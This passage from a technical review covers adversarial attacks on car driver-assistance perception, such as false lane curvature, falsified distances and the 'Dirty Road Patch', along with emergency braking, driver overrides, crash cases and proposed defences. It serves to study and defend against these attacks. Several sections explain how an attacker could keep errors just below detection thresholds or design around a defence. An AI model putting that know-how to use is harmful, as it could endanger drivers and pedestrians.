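| Vehicle struck | Honda CR-V in the centre lane | Hyundai Elantra in the left lane, which then hit a Toyota Prius |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |
| Braking before impact | None | None |

The car's data show that emergency braking was switched on in the San Antonio crash but did not request any braking. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres. A car at that speed would have begun to brake 293 metres from the Honda under the rule that Chen and colleagues simulated.

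Ford's system, by contrast, combines camera and radar data and brakes only when it detects a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary vehicle at high speed in conditions like these. Investigators could not reconstruct the system's confidence level in the San Antonio crash because the module that should have stored the sensor detections recorded nothing about the crash.

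Cruise control could not help either. Ford designed it not to slow down at speeds above 65 mph for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking hard for one of those on a highway would endanger the traffic behind. The decision is reasonable for cruise control alone, but at 75 mph it left the car dependent on emergency braking, which was also poor at recognising such stationary vehicles. Ford's owner's manual does not specifically mention the 65 mph limit.

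The NTSB placed the main responsibility on the drivers. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver was looking mostly at the centre screen, following directions to a charging station. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone. The NTSB also found that the failure of Ford's automation, including emergency braking, to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the San Antonio crash.

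The Ford crashes involved no attacker, and they show that a car can hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed without braking even when nothing has interfered with its camera. Such a crash is therefore not in itself evidence of an attack. The crashes also suggest that the simulations overestimate how well emergency braking works. Both simulation studies gave the braking system a vehicle it could recognise, and in the runs with independent sensing, Chen and colleagues also gave it the correct distance. In San Antonio, a production system with a working camera and radar did not recognise the stationary vehicle.

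### When emergency braking is switched off

A driver can turn off the Mach-E's emergency braking and still use BlueCruise. The setting lasts until the driver next starts the car. The NTSB recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Shepardson reports that Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations, and that NHTSA had three investigations into BlueCruise pending.

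Installing another driver-assistance system can also disable emergency braking, without the driver choosing this each time. Zhou and colleagues note that some car models lose their factory emergency braking when the owner installs OpenPilot, while others, like the Camry in the 2021 trials, keep it. On models that lose it, only the driver and the command checks remain as safeguards. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, those two safeguards prevented 45% of the accidents caused by false distances.

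On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Uber disabled the car's factory emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Uber's software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and did not brake in time.

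The Uber crash shows the danger of resolving a conflict between two systems by disabling one. Volvo's system had its own sensors and software, and it might have braked when Uber's did not. Because Uber's car was a prototype with a trained operator, the crash does not indicate how risky Level 2 cars are.

### When braking is not enough

Emergency braking can also work as designed and still not remove the danger. In the simulations with false curvature, independent emergency braking prevented only 40.83% of the accidents, because braking doesn't return a car to its lane. Emergency braking with shared sensing prevented almost as many, 40.00%, because this attack left the distance to the lead vehicle correct.

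Emergency braking helped partly by luck. Chen and colleagues explain that the car was accelerating towards the lead vehicle, which triggered emergency braking and stopped the car before it left the lane. Without a lead vehicle, emergency braking would not have activated. Sato and colleagues designed their road patch for situations with no lead vehicle, so the 40% is probably too high for the road-patch attack, which the false curvature was meant to represent.

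Braking also depends on grip. Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks with friction cut to a quarter of normal, about that of an icy road. In these runs, emergency braking used shared sensing, and the driver and command checks were active. The share of accidents prevented fell from 50.83% to 43.33% for false distances and from 47.27% to 18.33% for false curvature. On ice, a car that has started to leave its lane may keep sliding whether it brakes or steers.

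Finally, a car that stops in time can still be hit from behind, as Sato and colleagues point out. Suppose it makes an emergency stop from 50 mph with another car following two seconds behind, a gap of about 45 metres. If the following driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, their car travels 56 metres before it begins to slow. The two cars will collide unless that driver anticipates the stop or can brake harder than the car in front.

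## Conflicts between braking, steering and the driver

When several commands compete for the brakes or steering, an arbitration rule decides which one the car follows. The simplest rule is a fixed order of priority, like the one in Zhou and colleagues' simulator, which ranked emergency braking above the driver and the driver above cruise control. This order makes sense because the driver has to be able to overrule cruise control, which is a convenience, and emergency braking is meant for moments when the driver has missed something. Chen and colleagues also put emergency braking first, but the only sources they cite for doing so are a company blog and a university news item.

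Another possible rule for the brakes is to obey whichever command brakes hardest. Steering has no equivalent rule, because neither left nor right is always safer. Averaging a left swerve and a right swerve could send the car straight into the obstacle that either command would have avoided.

Emergency braking and a driver turning the wheel use different actuators, so a car can carry out both commands at once. But braking and steering share the grip of the same tyres, which limits the combined acceleration to roughly

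a_braking² + a_sideways² ≤ (μg)²

where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is 9.8 m/s². On a dry road with μ close to 1, a car braking at 8 m/s² can still accelerate sideways at up to 5.7 m/s². With a quarter of that friction, a car braking at 2.4 m/s² has only about 0.5 m/s² left for steering. On a dry road, then, grip is seldom the obstacle to doing both.

### Drifting towards a vehicle alongside

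Suppose a car is travelling at 50 mph in the middle of a 3.6-metre highway lane, with a slower vehicle ahead and another vehicle alongside in the left lane, also at 50 mph. A false lane line then turns the car 2° to the left. If the two vehicles side by side are both as wide as the RAV4 in the road-patch study, they start 1.47 metres apart. The car drifts sideways at 22.4 × sin 2° ≈ 0.78 m/s and would touch the vehicle beside it in about 1.9 seconds.

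If emergency braking slows the car at 8 m/s² and its heading stays the same, the car stops after 31 metres, having moved about 1.1 metres sideways. It may avoid the vehicle ahead, and it drops back from the one alongside before they touch. But it stops with its left side more than 0.3 metres over the line, where the next vehicle in that lane could hit it. If lane centering keeps steering left during the stop, the car ends up even further over.

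Steering back corrects the sideways drift much better. A sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² to the right would cancel the drift in 0.4 seconds, after only another 0.15 metres. But it would do nothing about the slower vehicle ahead, and it requires a correct view of the lane. The lane-centering function that caused the drift still receives the false line as input, so its next command may be to steer left again. The driver can see the real lane but may need seconds to react.

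### When more safeguards did worse

Chen and colleagues simulated this kind of conflict by falsifying the curvature of the planned path, both alone and together with the distance to the lead vehicle. Without safeguards, 95.83% of the combined attacks ended in a lane departure or side collision, and the other 4.17% in a forward collision. The table shows the share of accidents that each set of safeguards prevented, normally over 120 runs per combination.

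| Safeguards | False curvature | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, shared sensing | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| Emergency braking, independent sensing | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Driver | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and command checks | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Driver, command checks and shared emergency braking | 47.27% | 50.00% |
| Driver, command checks and independent emergency braking | 53.33% | 51.67% |

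Emergency braking helped against false curvature only because there was a lead vehicle to brake for. The combined attack also gave emergency braking with shared sensing a false distance, which reduced this benefit.

The simulated driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents under the combined attack. Adding command checks and emergency braking lowered this to between 50% and 51.67%. Chen and colleagues think this happened because emergency braking took priority over the driver, even in situations the driver would have handled better.

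The paper's table gives this explanation little support. Without emergency braking, the driver and command checks prevented only 38.33% of accidents, so the loss was already present. Adding emergency braking raised the figure. In all three types of attack, whenever two sets of safeguards differed only in emergency braking, the set that included it prevented more accidents.

The command checks may account for the loss, but it isn't clear how. They limit braking to 3.5 m/s², and if the simulation applied that limit to the driver's braking too, the driver would have slowed the car less. But then the checks should also have led to more accidents in the false-distance attacks, where hard braking matters most. In those attacks, the driver prevented 40% of accidents alone and 45% with the checks. The loss in the combined attack is unlikely to be due to chance, since the number of accidents prevented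 fell from 83 in 120 runs to 46.

The driver steered in 32.5% of the combined attacks with only the command checks added, but in 12.5% once independent emergency braking was added as well, which does fit the researchers' explanation. Emergency braking may have overridden the driver, or it may have stopped the car before the driver needed to steer. Testing the driver and emergency braking without the command checks would help settle the question, but Chen and colleagues did not do this.

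### How quickly a driver would have to react

The driver in these simulations is a set of fixed rules. The driver brakes hard after a collision warning, an unexpected acceleration or another vehicle cutting in, and holds the steering angle steady while braking. If the lane departure warning sounds or the car comes within 0.5 metres of a lane line, the driver steers back to the middle of the lane. The driver never looks away and always reacts after the same delay, normally 2.5 seconds.

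Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks with other delays and with the driver as the only safeguard. The table shows the share of accidents prevented.

| Reaction time | False distance | False curvature | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53.33% | 77.50% | 70.83% |
| 1.5 s | 55.00% | 55.83% | 70.00% |
| 2.0 s | 55.00% | 58.11% | 68.33% |
| 2.5 s | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| 3.0 s | 43.33% | 52.50% | 60.83% |
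| 3.5 s | 41.67% | 40.00% | 53.33% |

Differences of a few points may be chance, which would explain why a driver who reacted in 3 seconds sometimes did slightly better than one who reacted in 2.5. A fast reaction helped most against false curvature. Against false distances, reacting in less than 2 seconds brought no further gain. (The outcomes published for false distances and a 2.5-second driver add up to only 92%, so that figure is less certain than the others.)

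The figures for false curvature look high compared with the road-patch study, in which the car reached the lane line in about 0.9 seconds, too soon for even a driver who reacted in one second. The curvature error in these simulations may have moved the car more slowly. In four of the six scenarios, the car also came within 0.5 metres of a lane line without any attack, so OpenPilot's ordinary wandering may have triggered the driver's response early.

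The lane departure warning could also still alert the simulated driver, because the attack changed the planned curvature but left the detected lane lines correct. In the Camry trials, the lane lines were false and the warning never sounded.

### Whether drivers would distrust a dirty road patch

A driver could avoid the problem by taking over before the car reaches the patch. Sato, Shen and colleagues, in *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle* (2021), surveyed 100 people online to find out how many would. The participants imagined that lane centering was steering their car, looked at still images of the road ahead at 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 second before the attack would succeed, and answered for each image whether they would take over. The researchers did not tell them the survey was about security.

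The survey included three versions of the adversarial patch, from faint to conspicuous, and a plain road patch for comparison. Even with the most conspicuous version, fewer than 25% of participants chose to take over before the attack began to affect the steering. Fewer than 20% did so at least 2.5 seconds before that point, when an average driver would still have time to react. With the two fainter versions, fewer than 15% chose to take over that early, about the same as with the plain patch.

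A driver who noticed nothing until the car began to swerve would have about one second to react. Sato and colleagues calculate that this would leave 0.25 seconds to recognise the danger, instead of the usual 1.75.

The survey measured what people said they would do, not what they did in a car. Participants were 32 years old on average, and the researchers accepted only people who would leave lane centering on when there was no patch. This makes sense for a study of people who use the function, but it also selects those most inclined to trust it. All the images came from one local road. Sato and colleagues argue that real drivers would take over less often, because the digitally inserted patches may have looked unnatural and because a highway patch would be harder to see from a distance. Survey participants were also looking at the road, whereas a driver might not be.

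### A distracted driver in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, drove through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In the lawsuit that followed, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida described the driver's attention in detail in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

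The driver had switched on Autopilot, which limited the cruise speed to 45 mph on that road. He then used the accelerator to reach 62 mph while the car continued to steer. The dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. About a minute later, he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and emergency braking did not activate.

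Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash and displayed an alert. At 62 mph, a car travels about 46 metres in that time, but even a driver who brakes immediately at 8 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop.

In this crash, the driver had overridden one function while another kept working. A UN regulation on Level 2 systems, published on EUR-Lex, says that a system temporarily drops from Level 2 to Level 1 when it provides only steering or only speed control. The regulation did not govern this Tesla, but the distinction helps describe this crash. The driver had taken over part of the speed control, perhaps without realising how much of the braking he had also taken over. He testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

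The driver had owned the car for three months and had accumulated 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, many of them less than ten minutes apart. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings. The system had evidently detected his inattention, but the warnings had not changed his behaviour.

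The case is weaker evidence that Autopilot caused the inattention. An expert for the plaintiffs accepted that drivers also use phones in cars without Autopilot and that this driver might have crashed anyway. One driver's record also can't show how closely most people supervise a Level 2 car, although the fatal Ford crashes in Texas and Pennsylvania involved distraction too.

Researchers at Western University in Canada have received funding to study how attackers could exploit drivers' habits in Level 2 cars, according to Western News. For example, an attacker who knew how people usually respond to alerts, and how long they take to resume control, could time an attack for when the driver is least likely to take over successfully. The team, led by Atrisha Sarkar, is building models and simulations that include the driver as part of the security system, but has not yet reported results.

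According to *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), most existing research on defences treats detecting an attack separately from controlling the car, offers only a few predefined responses, or has no strategy for involving the driver as the danger grows.

### How production cars give way to the driver

In the Key Largo case, the parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking. Many production cars let the driver suppress emergency braking this way, which is the reverse of the priority order in the simulations. UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars, requires that the driver be able to override the system at any time by a conscious action, such as steering or pressing the accelerator all the way down (2020 text on MarkLines). The UN regulation for heavy vehicles has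 the same provision (also on EUR-Lex).

The exact rules differ by manufacturer. The next table compares the instructions in Toyota's *PCS (Pre-Collision System)*, Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist* for the Model S, and Nissan's owner's manual for the 2025 Leaf.

| Driver's action | Toyota | Tesla | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | May prevent emergency braking; heavy or sudden steering cancels it | A sharp turn prevents or stops it | Stops it if the driver turns far enough to avoid the collision; may also delay or prevent it |
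| Pressing the accelerator | A strong press may prevent it or cancels it | Hard acceleration stops it | Stops it; may also delay or prevent it |
| Pressing the brake | May delay it | Pressing and releasing the pedal stops it | May delay or prevent it |

Honda's *Collision Mitigation Braking System (CMBS)* describes a higher threshold for overriding emergency braking with the accelerator. Braking continues if the driver presses the pedal partway and stops only if the driver presses it fully.

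These rules assume that a driver who steers or accelerates hard has seen the danger and is avoiding it. The assumption can fail when the car drifts towards a vehicle alongside. A driver who suddenly notices the drift may jerk the wheel to the right. This is the correct response to the lane error, but it may cancel emergency braking for the slower vehicle ahead, in which case the driver also has to brake.

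Toyota also has an emergency steering assist, which helps stabilise the car and keep it in its lane while the driver steers around an obstacle. It works at about 25 to 50 mph and only if there is enough space within the lane. Pressing the brake may cancel it, so in a Toyota with both functions, braking and steering can each cancel the car's help with the other. A false lane line might also affect the assist's estimate of the space available, although Toyota doesn't explain how the system measures that space.

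The steering rule may also explain why emergency braking never activated in the Camry trials. OpenPilot was turning the wheel as the car swerved towards the boxes, and Toyota's system might have classified this as a driver's evasive manoeuvre. Sato and colleagues instead point to the system's cautious tuning, and they did not test whether steering suppressed braking. Engineers could check by repeating the approach with a driver holding the wheel straight, or by recording whether Toyota's software distinguishes the driver's steering from another system's. If it can't, an attack on lane centering could disable emergency braking without altering any of the braking system's sensor data.

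Drivers need some way to override an advanced emergency braking system (AEBS) because it can activate for no good reason. At a UN working group in September 2025, France said its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports about emergency braking, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025). The car industry's representative replied that pressing the accelerator was one way to stop unwanted braking. This helps only a driver who realises within a second or two that the braking is a mistake.

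The accelerator is also a risky override, because a car can't easily distinguish a deliberate press from a mistaken one. In 2026, a Tesla Model 3, reportedly with its assistance system on, left the road and hit a house, killing a woman inside. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) quotes a Tesla executive, Ashok Elluswamy, as writing that the car was travelling at 73 mph and that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. This is Tesla's account, and police and NHTSA have opened investigations. If it is correct, the car carried out a driver's command that was far more dangerous than the system's.

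At low speeds, some cars limit the driver's control of the accelerator. Toyota's system can restrict acceleration below about 9 mph when the driver accelerates hard towards an obstacle, and Tesla's can reduce motor torque below 10 mph. A driver who accelerates hard towards a wall in a car park is more likely to have made a mistake than to be trying to escape danger.

Tesla has also begun to let software take over from the driver at higher speeds. With version 14.3.9, FSD (Supervised) can steer during manual driving if it detects an imminent collision that emergency braking may not prevent, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*. It may also take over if the driver is heavily distracted or has switched FSD off by accident. This could help a driver who reacts too late, but a false obstacle that previously caused only needless braking might now make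 the car swerve. Electrek reports that Tesla has not said how the software decides between braking and steering, or whether drivers can turn the feature off.

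## Defences against false perception

Emergency braking and a driver's override act only after a false perception has put the car in danger. Engineers can also try to stop the error earlier by cleaning the image, making the network harder to fool, comparing sensors, or having the car drive more cautiously when its perception is uncertain. If these measures fail, fixed limits on steering and speed commands still apply. A useful defence must leave ordinary driving intact and withstand adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs around it.

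### Filtering the image

An image filter alters every frame before the network receives it, to destroy the perturbation while keeping the road recognisable. Zhou and colleagues tested four filters against their cruise-control attack: JPEG compression, which discards fine detail; reduced bit depth, which rounds colours to fewer levels; random noise; and median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Sato and colleagues tested the same four types against the road patch, as well as an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it.

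Compression and reduced bit depth worked against the cruise-control attack only at settings that also caused hazards on unaltered images. At settings that kept normal driving safe, the attack succeeded every time. Noise and smoothing never stopped the attack, and they made the network worse at detecting the lead vehicle. Every filter helped against the road patch at some setting, but those settings also worsened normal lane keeping. At settings that kept the car in its lane in every scenario without an attack, the patch still succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases.

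This trade-off is hard to avoid when rounding pixel values. The cruise-control attack changed them by at most about 1.5% of the full range, or roughly 4 of 256 brightness levels. Rounding to 32 levels, each 8 apart, would erase many of those changes, but any that pushed a pixel across the boundary between two levels would grow to the full 8. A distant car or a worn lane line may differ from the road by only a few such steps, so coarser rounding soon removes details the network needs.

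Sato and colleagues suggest that the filters failed because they are mainly meant for invisible digital changes, not for a visible patch. But the filters also failed against the cruise-control attack, which used nearly invisible digital changes. Both attacks may work through the same image details that the network uses to find lanes and judge distance. An attacker who knows the filter can also include it when optimising the attack, so even a setting that worked in these tests might not work for long.

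*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested filters against scratches on a camera's cover, which shift the estimated depth. None of the image-enhancement methods removed the effect completely. In daytime, two of the methods left roughly 30% to 45% of the shift, so a 10-metre error would shrink to between 3 and 4.5 metres.

### Training the network on attacks

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the image. Developers look for network parameters θ that solve

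min_θ E[ max_δ L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here f is the network, y is the correct answer for image x, L measures the error, and E is the average over the training images. The inner part finds the perturbation δ, within a set limit, that misleads the current network most. The outer part adjusts the network to give the correct answer despite this perturbation. Training has to repeat the inner search many times, which takes a lot of computation, and it protects the network only against the kinds of perturbation that the developers included.

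Zhou et al. and Sato et al. both left adversarial training for future work, so it is unknown whether it would have stopped their attacks. Results for end-to-end planners suggest that it may protect against only some kinds of attack. In *Off the Rails*, a planner trained on deliberately varied images lost 10.2% of its driving score to a physical-style patch on one recorded drive, the smallest loss in that test, but it remained highly vulnerable to digital changes across the image. Another planner lost at most 3.3% when a single patch had to work on all the drives, but the paper attributes this to the difficulty of making such a patch rather than to the planner's robustness.

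A fair test of a hardened network needs a new attack designed against that network. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* retrained a depth network with simulated scratches on half its images, then measured each version's error without an attack and the extra error from an attack optimised against that version. Both measurements matter because retraining can make a network's depth estimates harder to shift simply by making them less accurate.

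Other methods aim to limit the patch's effect. PatchGuard, from 2021, restricts each part of the network to a small area of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few of the intermediate results. Zhou and colleagues count it among the defences that lose a lot of accuracy. The loss could be especially large for lane detection, where the network needs a wide view to infer a line that is worn or hidden. Some defences instead find the patch and blank it out, but Zhou and colleagues note that these need training on specific attacks.

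*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared adversarial training and image processing with two newer approaches, contrastive learning and diffusion models, using OpenPilot's distance estimates and a road-sign detector. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent the clean and altered versions of an image in a similar way. Diffusion models can rebuild a cleaner image from a noisy one. The comparison found both strengths and limitations. Time is one practical limit for diffusion models, because OpenPilot needs a result every 50 milliseconds and these models usually rebuild an image in many steps.

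### Comparing cameras, radar and lidar

A second sensor helps only if it produces a separate estimate. The two lenses of a stereo camera don't produce separate estimates, because the software needs both images to calculate one depth. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, scratches in front of one lens corrupted the depth estimate of a commercial stereo camera even though the other lens had a clear view.

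Separate estimates allow a cross-check. Averaging a camera and a radar passes on part of the camera's error, but software can first test whether the two distances differ by more than their normal errors would explain:

|z_camera − z_radar| > k √(σ_camera² + σ_radar²)

The z values are the two distances, the σ values are the sensors' typical errors and k sets how strict the test is. If the camera is typically off by 4 metres and the radar by 0.5 metres, then with k = 3 the alarm goes off when the distances differ by about 12 metres. This would catch the 15-metre error that Zhou and colleagues measured on the road. But an attacker who knew the threshold could keep the error just below it and still exceed the 10 metres that led to collisions in their simulations.

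A stricter threshold produces more false alarms. Even at k = 3, normally distributed errors exceed the limit in 0.27% of frames. At 20 frames per second, that is a false alarm about every 19 seconds if the errors in successive frames are independent. Requiring ten suspicious frames in a row would remove nearly all of these, but it would delay every real alarm by half a second. It also wouldn't remove false alarms caused by persistent errors, such as a radar echo from a bridge.

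Radar is little use for checking lane lines because paint is flat. Lidar can detect them by the small differences in how paint and asphalt reflect laser light. With lidar as a check, an attacker would have to mislead two different kinds of sensor in the same direction. Sato and colleagues considered this defence but did not test it, and they estimated that a suitable lidar cost $4,000 or more at the time.

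For stereo cameras, Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective against their repeating patterns and proposed a new one. It uses similarity scores, which measure how well a point in one image matches a point in the other, to detect and suppress false depths while the camera is running. A detector could look for the near-equal matches that repeating patterns produce, but a picket fence would also trigger it. If the software then discards the depth, it removes a wrong distance to the fence but leaves the car with no distance from the stereo camera. That might be enough for an attacker if no other sensor measures the distance.

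### When the map is wrong

Lane centering could also compare the detected lane with a detailed map. If the map shows a straight road and the camera detects a bend, one of them is wrong. Sato and colleagues consider this more feasible for Level 2 cars than adding lidar, although someone has to survey every road and keep the map up to date. They quote Tesla's description of such maps as a "non-scalable approach".

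They also expect false alarms, partly because lane detection makes ordinary errors and partly because the car's estimates of its position and heading are inexact. If the heading estimate is off by 1°, a lane line 50 metres ahead appears 50 × tan 1° ≈ 0.87 metres from its place on the map. That is more than the 0.735 metres a car must drift to reach the edge of a highway lane. A check strict enough to catch the attack at that range would also raise alarms over the car's own positioning errors.

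Road works cause a different kind of false alarm because they make the map out of date. If workers have moved a lane two metres to the left, the camera correctly detects the temporary lines, but the map still contains the old ones. A car that followed the map would steer towards the closed lane. The software can infer from the mismatch that one source is wrong, but not which one.

Slowing down and alerting the driver is safer than choosing a side, but it hands control to the driver in a narrow work zone and may surprise the traffic behind. It would also happen often. If a car met 200 altered work zones for every malicious patch, and the check reacted to all of them, 200 of its 201 alarms would be false, and drivers would learn to ignore them. Switching the check off near road works would avoid these false alarms, but the car could then miss the Dirty Road Patch, which looks like a road repair.

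### Consistency over time

A car can check its perception against its own movement without any extra sensor. At 50 mph it covers 1.12 metres between camera frames, so a stationary object should come 1.12 metres closer in each frame. The distance to a moving vehicle is less predictable, but it can only change so fast. If it grew by 15 metres in one frame, the vehicle ahead would have to be pulling away at 300 metres per second.

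A gradual error, like the one in Zhou and colleagues' attack, would probably pass this test. A 15-metre error that builds up over five seconds looks like a change of only 3 metres per second in relative speed.

Waiting to see whether the road really bends where the lane-detection network reports a bend can be too slow. At 45 mph, a car takes two seconds to reach a bend reported 40 metres ahead, while the road patch needed only about 0.9 seconds to push the car out of its lane. In a 2021 workshop paper, Liang and colleagues proposed comparing consecutive frames and reusing recent results that seemed more reliable, but they did not test either idea.

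### Detectors tested in closed loop

Most of these checks have only been proposed or tested on recorded images. Two papers from 2026 report tests of attack detectors in CARLA, with the simulated car driving on its own perception. *AD²* (2026) presents a detector for end-to-end driving agents and studies three existing attacks. The agents drove one 1,130-metre route with dense traffic, so they encountered many other vehicles but little variety of road. False alarms would be likely to appear on more varied roads.

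*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) presents PoseGuard, which protects cars that share lidar data. In the attack, one car sends false data that shifts another vehicle's apparent position by up to half a metre. The car receiving the data can then brake needlessly because a vehicle in the next lane appears to be in its path, or hit a stopped car that appears to be out of its path. PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 runs.

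With only 22 runs, a detector that misses 13% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. All of those runs contained an attack, so they don't measure false alarms. PoseGuard checks data from other vehicles, so it would not help a Level 2 car that relies on its own camera.

### Steering with an uncertain lane

In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), Jiao, Liang and colleagues tried to limit what the car does if a patch misleads the network. They built on the finding by Liang and colleagues that OpenPilot's confidence in the lane lines drops near a road patch. In one simulation, confidence dropped when the car was still about 10 metres short of the patch and had not begun to drift, which gives about half a second of warning at 45 mph.

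Low confidence activates a second network, which estimates two kinds of uncertainty for each of 192 points along a lane line. Data uncertainty comes from noise in the image. The network predicts a position μ and a variance σ² for every point, and training minimises

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² ÷ 2σ²

where y is the true position. A small variance makes the second term large when the position is wrong, while a large variance makes the first term large. The network does best by giving a variance that matches its actual squared error.

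Model uncertainty arises where the network has too little relevant training. To estimate it, the software runs the network 20 times on the same image, each time randomly switching off 20% of the units in certain layers. If the 20 outputs differ widely, the training provides little basis for any of them. The software adds the two variances, so standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 metres combine to √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 metres.

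The planner then moves both lane lines inwards by the combined uncertainty. With 0.5 metres on each side, a 3.6-metre lane becomes a corridor 2.6 metres wide. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the corridor narrows to a point somewhere ahead. The planner calculates a cautious path through it, giving more weight to whichever line is less uncertain, and blends this with OpenPilot's own path:

Final path = (1 − c) × cautious path + c × OpenPilot's path

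where c is the confidence in the lane lines. At a confidence of 0.2, the cautious path makes up 80% of the result. The steering controller also adds a penalty that rises steeply as the car nears the edge of the corridor, and the car brakes at the maximum rate allowed until confidence recovers or it reaches a minimum speed.

The system also stores its last seven perception results, which cover only 0.35 seconds, and uses the one with the highest confidence. This can bridge a brief disturbance, but one of the simulated patches was 96 metres long, which takes 4.8 seconds to cross at 45 mph. All seven stored results would soon come from frames showing the patch.

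In closed-loop simulation, the original OpenPilot drifted 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways, and the modified version drifted 0.1 to 0.4 metres. Jiao and colleagues report this reduction in drift as an improvement of 55.34% to 90.76%, which is not a share of crashes prevented. A drift of 0.4 metres keeps the car within a highway lane but exceeds the 0.285 metres that Sato and colleagues allow on a narrow local road. On recorded highway images, where the defence could not slow the car, it reduced the drift by about 66.8%.

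Without an attack, the modified system stayed in the middle of the lane on a straight four-lane highway. Worn paint, rain or snow would be a harder test, because they might also lower the network's confidence and make the car brake hard unnecessarily. Jiao and colleagues used the original road patch, whose designers had not tried to keep the network confident. An adaptive attacker could try to bend the detected lane without lowering confidence, so that the defence would never start. An attacker who only wanted to make the car brake would have an easier task.

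### A learned controller that moved the hazard

Chen and colleagues tested a defence that takes over the driving completely. They trained a small recurrent network on driving without attacks. It processes the last 0.2 seconds of the car's speed, distance to the lead vehicle, lane positions and previous commands as a sequence, and calculates its own throttle and steering commands.

The system compares these with OpenPilot's commands 100 times a second and keeps a running total of the disagreement:

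S_new = max(0, S + δ − b)

Here δ is the current disagreement and b is an allowance for normal differences. When S exceeds a threshold, the learned controller takes over until the disagreement falls below b. Brief differences rarely trigger this takeover, but small lasting ones can. An attacker who kept the disagreement below b would never trigger it.

Chen and colleagues assumed that the learned controller had correct sensor data throughout. The table compares the controller's accidents with those of OpenPilot without any safeguards.

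| Error introduced | Forward collisions, no safeguards | Forward collisions, learned controller | Lane departures or side collisions, no safeguards | Lane departures or side collisions, learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False distance | 82.50% | 1.67% | 17.50% | 65.83% |
| False curvature | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60.00% |
| Both | 4.17% | 0% | 95.83% | 76.92% |

When the perceived distances were false, the controller reduced forward collisions from 99 runs to 2 but raised lane departures and side collisions from 21 to 79. Overall, it prevented 32.5% of accidents, while emergency braking with an independent sensor prevented all of them.

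The attack had corrupted only the distance, so OpenPilot's steering output was still sound. The learned controller replaced the steering as well as the throttle, and it was poor at keeping the car in its lane. Runs that no longer end in a forward collision also give the car more time to drift out of its lane, but that can't be the main reason, since OpenPilot had only 12 accidents of any kind in 120 runs without an attack.

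A repair can therefore move the hazard if it takes over a function that was working or changes the conditions in which another function operates. Replacing only the throttle command would have avoided the first problem here. The second is harder to avoid. For example, the defence by Jiao and colleagues reduces a steering error partly by braking, which exposes the car to the traffic behind.

The assumption of correct data also weakens the case for a learned controller. If the car has a second, trustworthy measurement of the distance, it could give that measurement to the ordinary cruise control. An attacker who could falsify both measurements would mislead the learned controller too.

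### Limits on commands

The last check comes just before a command reaches the car. OpenPilot's limits on acceleration and braking stop the most extreme errors with almost no computation. However, accelerating at the permitted 2 m/s² for three seconds still adds 13 mph and brings the car 9 metres closer to the vehicle ahead than it would otherwise be.

Zhou and colleagues tested an attack that directly falsified the acceleration commands while keeping them within the limits. The command checks and the simulated driver prevented only 18.1% of the collisions. Turning on emergency braking raised this to 79.7%, because the attack didn't deceive the braking system's camera. Some cars encrypt the messages that carry the commands, which makes such tampering harder but doesn't protect against a false image.

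Steering limits already make a single false frame harmless, but tightening them would gain little time. The drift grows roughly with the cube of time, so halving the permitted steering rate would delay the road patch's success only from about 0.9 to 1.1 seconds. Delaying it to 2.5 seconds would require cutting the rate from 25° per second to about 1.2°, and the car would then struggle with ordinary bends.

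Limits that depend on the situation could be more useful. For example, the car might block acceleration at a short headway but allow the full 2 m/s² on an empty road. But if the distance measurement comes from the camera that the attack has fooled, the rule would permit the acceleration it should block.

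## How attacks and interactions are tested

To measure success, some studies of attacks and defences count wrong outputs from the network, others measure how far the car drifts, and others count crashes. These measures can give different results because some perception errors barely change the steering or speed, while others build up over many frames.

### Lane-detection accuracy and drift

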